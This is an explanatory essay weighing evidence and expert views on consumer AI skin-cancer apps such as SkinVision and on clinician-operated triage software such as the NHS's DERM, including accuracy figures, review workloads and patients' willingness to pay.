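In June 2022 the British Association of Dermatologists warned that AI apps for diagnosing skin cancer were endangering the public (*Doctors issue warning about dangerous AI-based diagnostic skin cancer apps*). It cited a YouGov survey of 2,057 British adults, in which 41% said they would trust an AI app to spot skin cancer but only 4% were very confident that they could judge whether an app does what it claims. Rubeta Matin, who chaired the association's AI group, called it dishonest to advertise mole checks and then deny in the small print that the app is a diagnostic device.

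That August, in *AI diagnostic apps for skin cancer*, the British Association of Dermatologists (2022) advised people to avoid any skin-cancer app without a class IIa or higher mark. SkinVision's app would now meet that requirement, but the association also warned that makers may never have tested an approved device in real-world settings.

By July 2025 the association was calling for investment and clearer rules to help hospitals adopt AI safely. Matin was "keen to see" whether AI could safely reduce the number of referred patients who don't need to be seen. This is consistent with the earlier warnings, which were about apps that people use without a doctor.

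In Practical Dermatology's *Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* (2022), Veronica Rotemberg of Memorial Sloan Kettering said she had not seen an app she could recommend for personal use. The apps in her small study were right 59% of the time on average. She feared that they would miss melanomas and, if hundreds of millions of people used them, overwhelm dermatologists with benign lesions.

In mid-2023 Roxana Daneshjou, the Stanford dermatologist who led the work on the Diverse Dermatology Images set, told The Hospitalist that consumer diagnosis "makes me nervous". She wanted makers to run good consumer studies with follow-up before release, and to find out how often people seek care after a worrying result. The SPOT trial comes close to such a study, but SkinVision's app was already on sale when the trial began.

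The most recent position is that of Murad Alam, whose team published its test of ten apps on 1 December 2026. According to ABC News, the researchers recommend following the ABCDE signs and speaking to a medical provider about any worrying spot, instead of relying solely on an app. Angela Lamb, who was not part of the team, goes further and rejects using the apps even to decide which spots a doctor should see. The test gives strong reason to distrust an app picked at random, but it does not rule out that a better one could help some people.

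### The case for wider access

Justin Ko of Stanford thinks holding the technology back also does harm, because some people go without screening for lack of specialists. He told The Hospitalist in 2023 that there was "a risk of holding too high of a bar", but he wanted significant research showing that such tools get people treated.

Developers cite long waiting times as a reason to use these tools. In its *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter*, Skin Analytics (2023) reports that 11% of urgent skin-cancer referrals in England, or 17,454 patients in a single quarter, were waiting more than four weeks for a first assessment. The company has an interest in the argument because it sells software to shorten those waits, but the dermatologists' association describes the same strain. The figures make a good case for software that removes harmless lesions from the queue, but not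 for a home app that adds people to it, as SkinVision's app seems to have done in the SPOT trial.

Some supporters are less concerned with any particular product than with who leads the changes in skin care. In *JMIR Dermatology*, du Crest and co-authors (2026) argue that dermatologists should lead because big technology companies are already changing the field.

According to an ethical analysis summarised in the Technical University of Munich's *Should Dermatologists Recommend Direct-to-Consumer App-Based Remote Diagnostics?*, consumer apps are acceptable in rigorously vetted cases, particularly for detecting skin cancer. Under its preferred approach, a professional oversees the first diagnosis and apps help with monitoring afterwards. This may be less safe than it sounds, because there is little evidence that monitoring moles at home finds melanoma earlier.

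### Triage for people who are already worried

Marlies Wakkee's team plans to test the app as triage for people who already have a worrying spot, MDedge reports. This could reduce needless GP visits without prompting visits from people who wouldn't otherwise have gone. In June 2026, SkinVision launched SkinVision Pro, a platform that connects medical practices to its service.

The main harm would be missed cancers, because a low rating carries more risk for these patients than for the average app user. Staff would also have to help patients who cannot use the app alone. GPs might get less practice at recognising skin cancer, though this is only a prediction.

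Whether people with low ratings would really stay at home, and whether doctors would still find the missed cancers in time, remains untested.

### A specialist behind every result

A dermatologist who checked every photograph would correct some of the software's errors before they did harm. In the Dutch insurance study, most of the ratings that dermatologists changed were high ones. Checking only the high ratings would save a lot of work, but it would miss low ratings that falsely reassure people.

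Full review takes a lot of specialist time. If a dermatologist spent two minutes on each of the 600,000 checks SkinVision counted in the Netherlands in 2025, the work would take 20,000 hours, or 12 to 13 full-time jobs at 1,600 hours a year. A wealthy country might manage this, but Swain and colleagues consider large-scale teledermatology unrealistic given the global shortage of dermatologists. They also cite research in which AI with a dermatologist's check was more cost-effective than face-to-face assessment, but it covered patients a doctor had already referred, so the result may not apply to photographs taken at home.

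People trust the results more when doctors review them, but nobody has shown that reviewing every result helps doctors find more biopsy-confirmed cancers or find them earlier.

Users might pay for some of this work. European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input* describes a survey of 1,953 Dutch people between August 2022 and February 2023. The median amount they would pay was €5 for an AI app alone, €20 for an app with a teledermatologist and €50 for seeing a dermatologist in person. Older people were willing to pay more for all three.

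The prices were hypothetical, and only about 17% of the people invited completed the questionnaire. Respondents' average age was 58, and 95% described their skin as light. Some gave low figures because they thought healthcare should be free, not necessarily because they saw little value in the service. Others distrusted AI or thought it added little.

*Consumer preference and willingness-to-pay for direct-to-consumer mobile-teledermoscopy services in Australia*, a survey of 199 people, also found a preference for professional involvement. Respondents would pay an extra 41 Australian dollars to have a dermatologist review their images remotely instead of having a GP examine their lesions in person, apparently because the specialist's expertise mattered more to them than a face-to-face visit.

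### Tools in clinicians' hands

If clinicians operate the tool, they can choose the lesion, take a better picture and examine the rest of the skin. Wakkee said they would need more advanced technology than the app in her trial. England's public health service, the NHS, already uses such a tool, DERM, on a large scale. DERM analyses images of lesions after an urgent referral, and the NHS can discharge patients whose lesions it rates as benign without a dermatologist seeing them. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that DERM would go live in 18 more hospital trusts, in a region of 9 million people.

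Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, expects the software to let the region discharge up to a third of urgent referrals early and free 27,000 appointments a year. Its own monitoring data suggest that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and that 99.5% of its all-clears are correct. These figures are consistent with each other. If 60 of 1,000 referred patients had cancer, DERM would miss about one of them, and if it cleared 333 patients in all, about 99.6% of its all-clears would be correct.

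If each freed appointment represents one discharged patient, even a 0.5% error rate would mean that about 135 of the 27,000 people sent home each year have cancer. Dermatologists also miss cancers, so this figure should be compared with the number they would miss among the same patients.

A tool's result for melanoma can also be weaker than its overall figure. In a test described in Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026), the related DERM+ software flagged every squamous cell carcinoma and 99.2% of basal cell carcinomas, but only 93.7% of melanomas.

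The health service has to pay for the software, the lenses and the staff who take the pictures. Stanciuc reports that neither the company nor the NHS has disclosed the contract's value. In May 2025, NICE recommended DERM only for early use while researchers gather more evidence, according to Skin Analytics. In NICE's *Safety considerations*, experts warn that these tools have had too little training and testing on black and brown skin and could miss rare cancers.

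DERM Zero, the smartphone version for GP practices, does not require a clinician to review the result (O'Shea, 2026, *DERM Zero enables clinical grade skin check on smartphone*). Skipping this review would save more staff time, but it removes some of the protection that makes clinician-operated tools attractive, and a patient cleared this way may never have a full skin examination.
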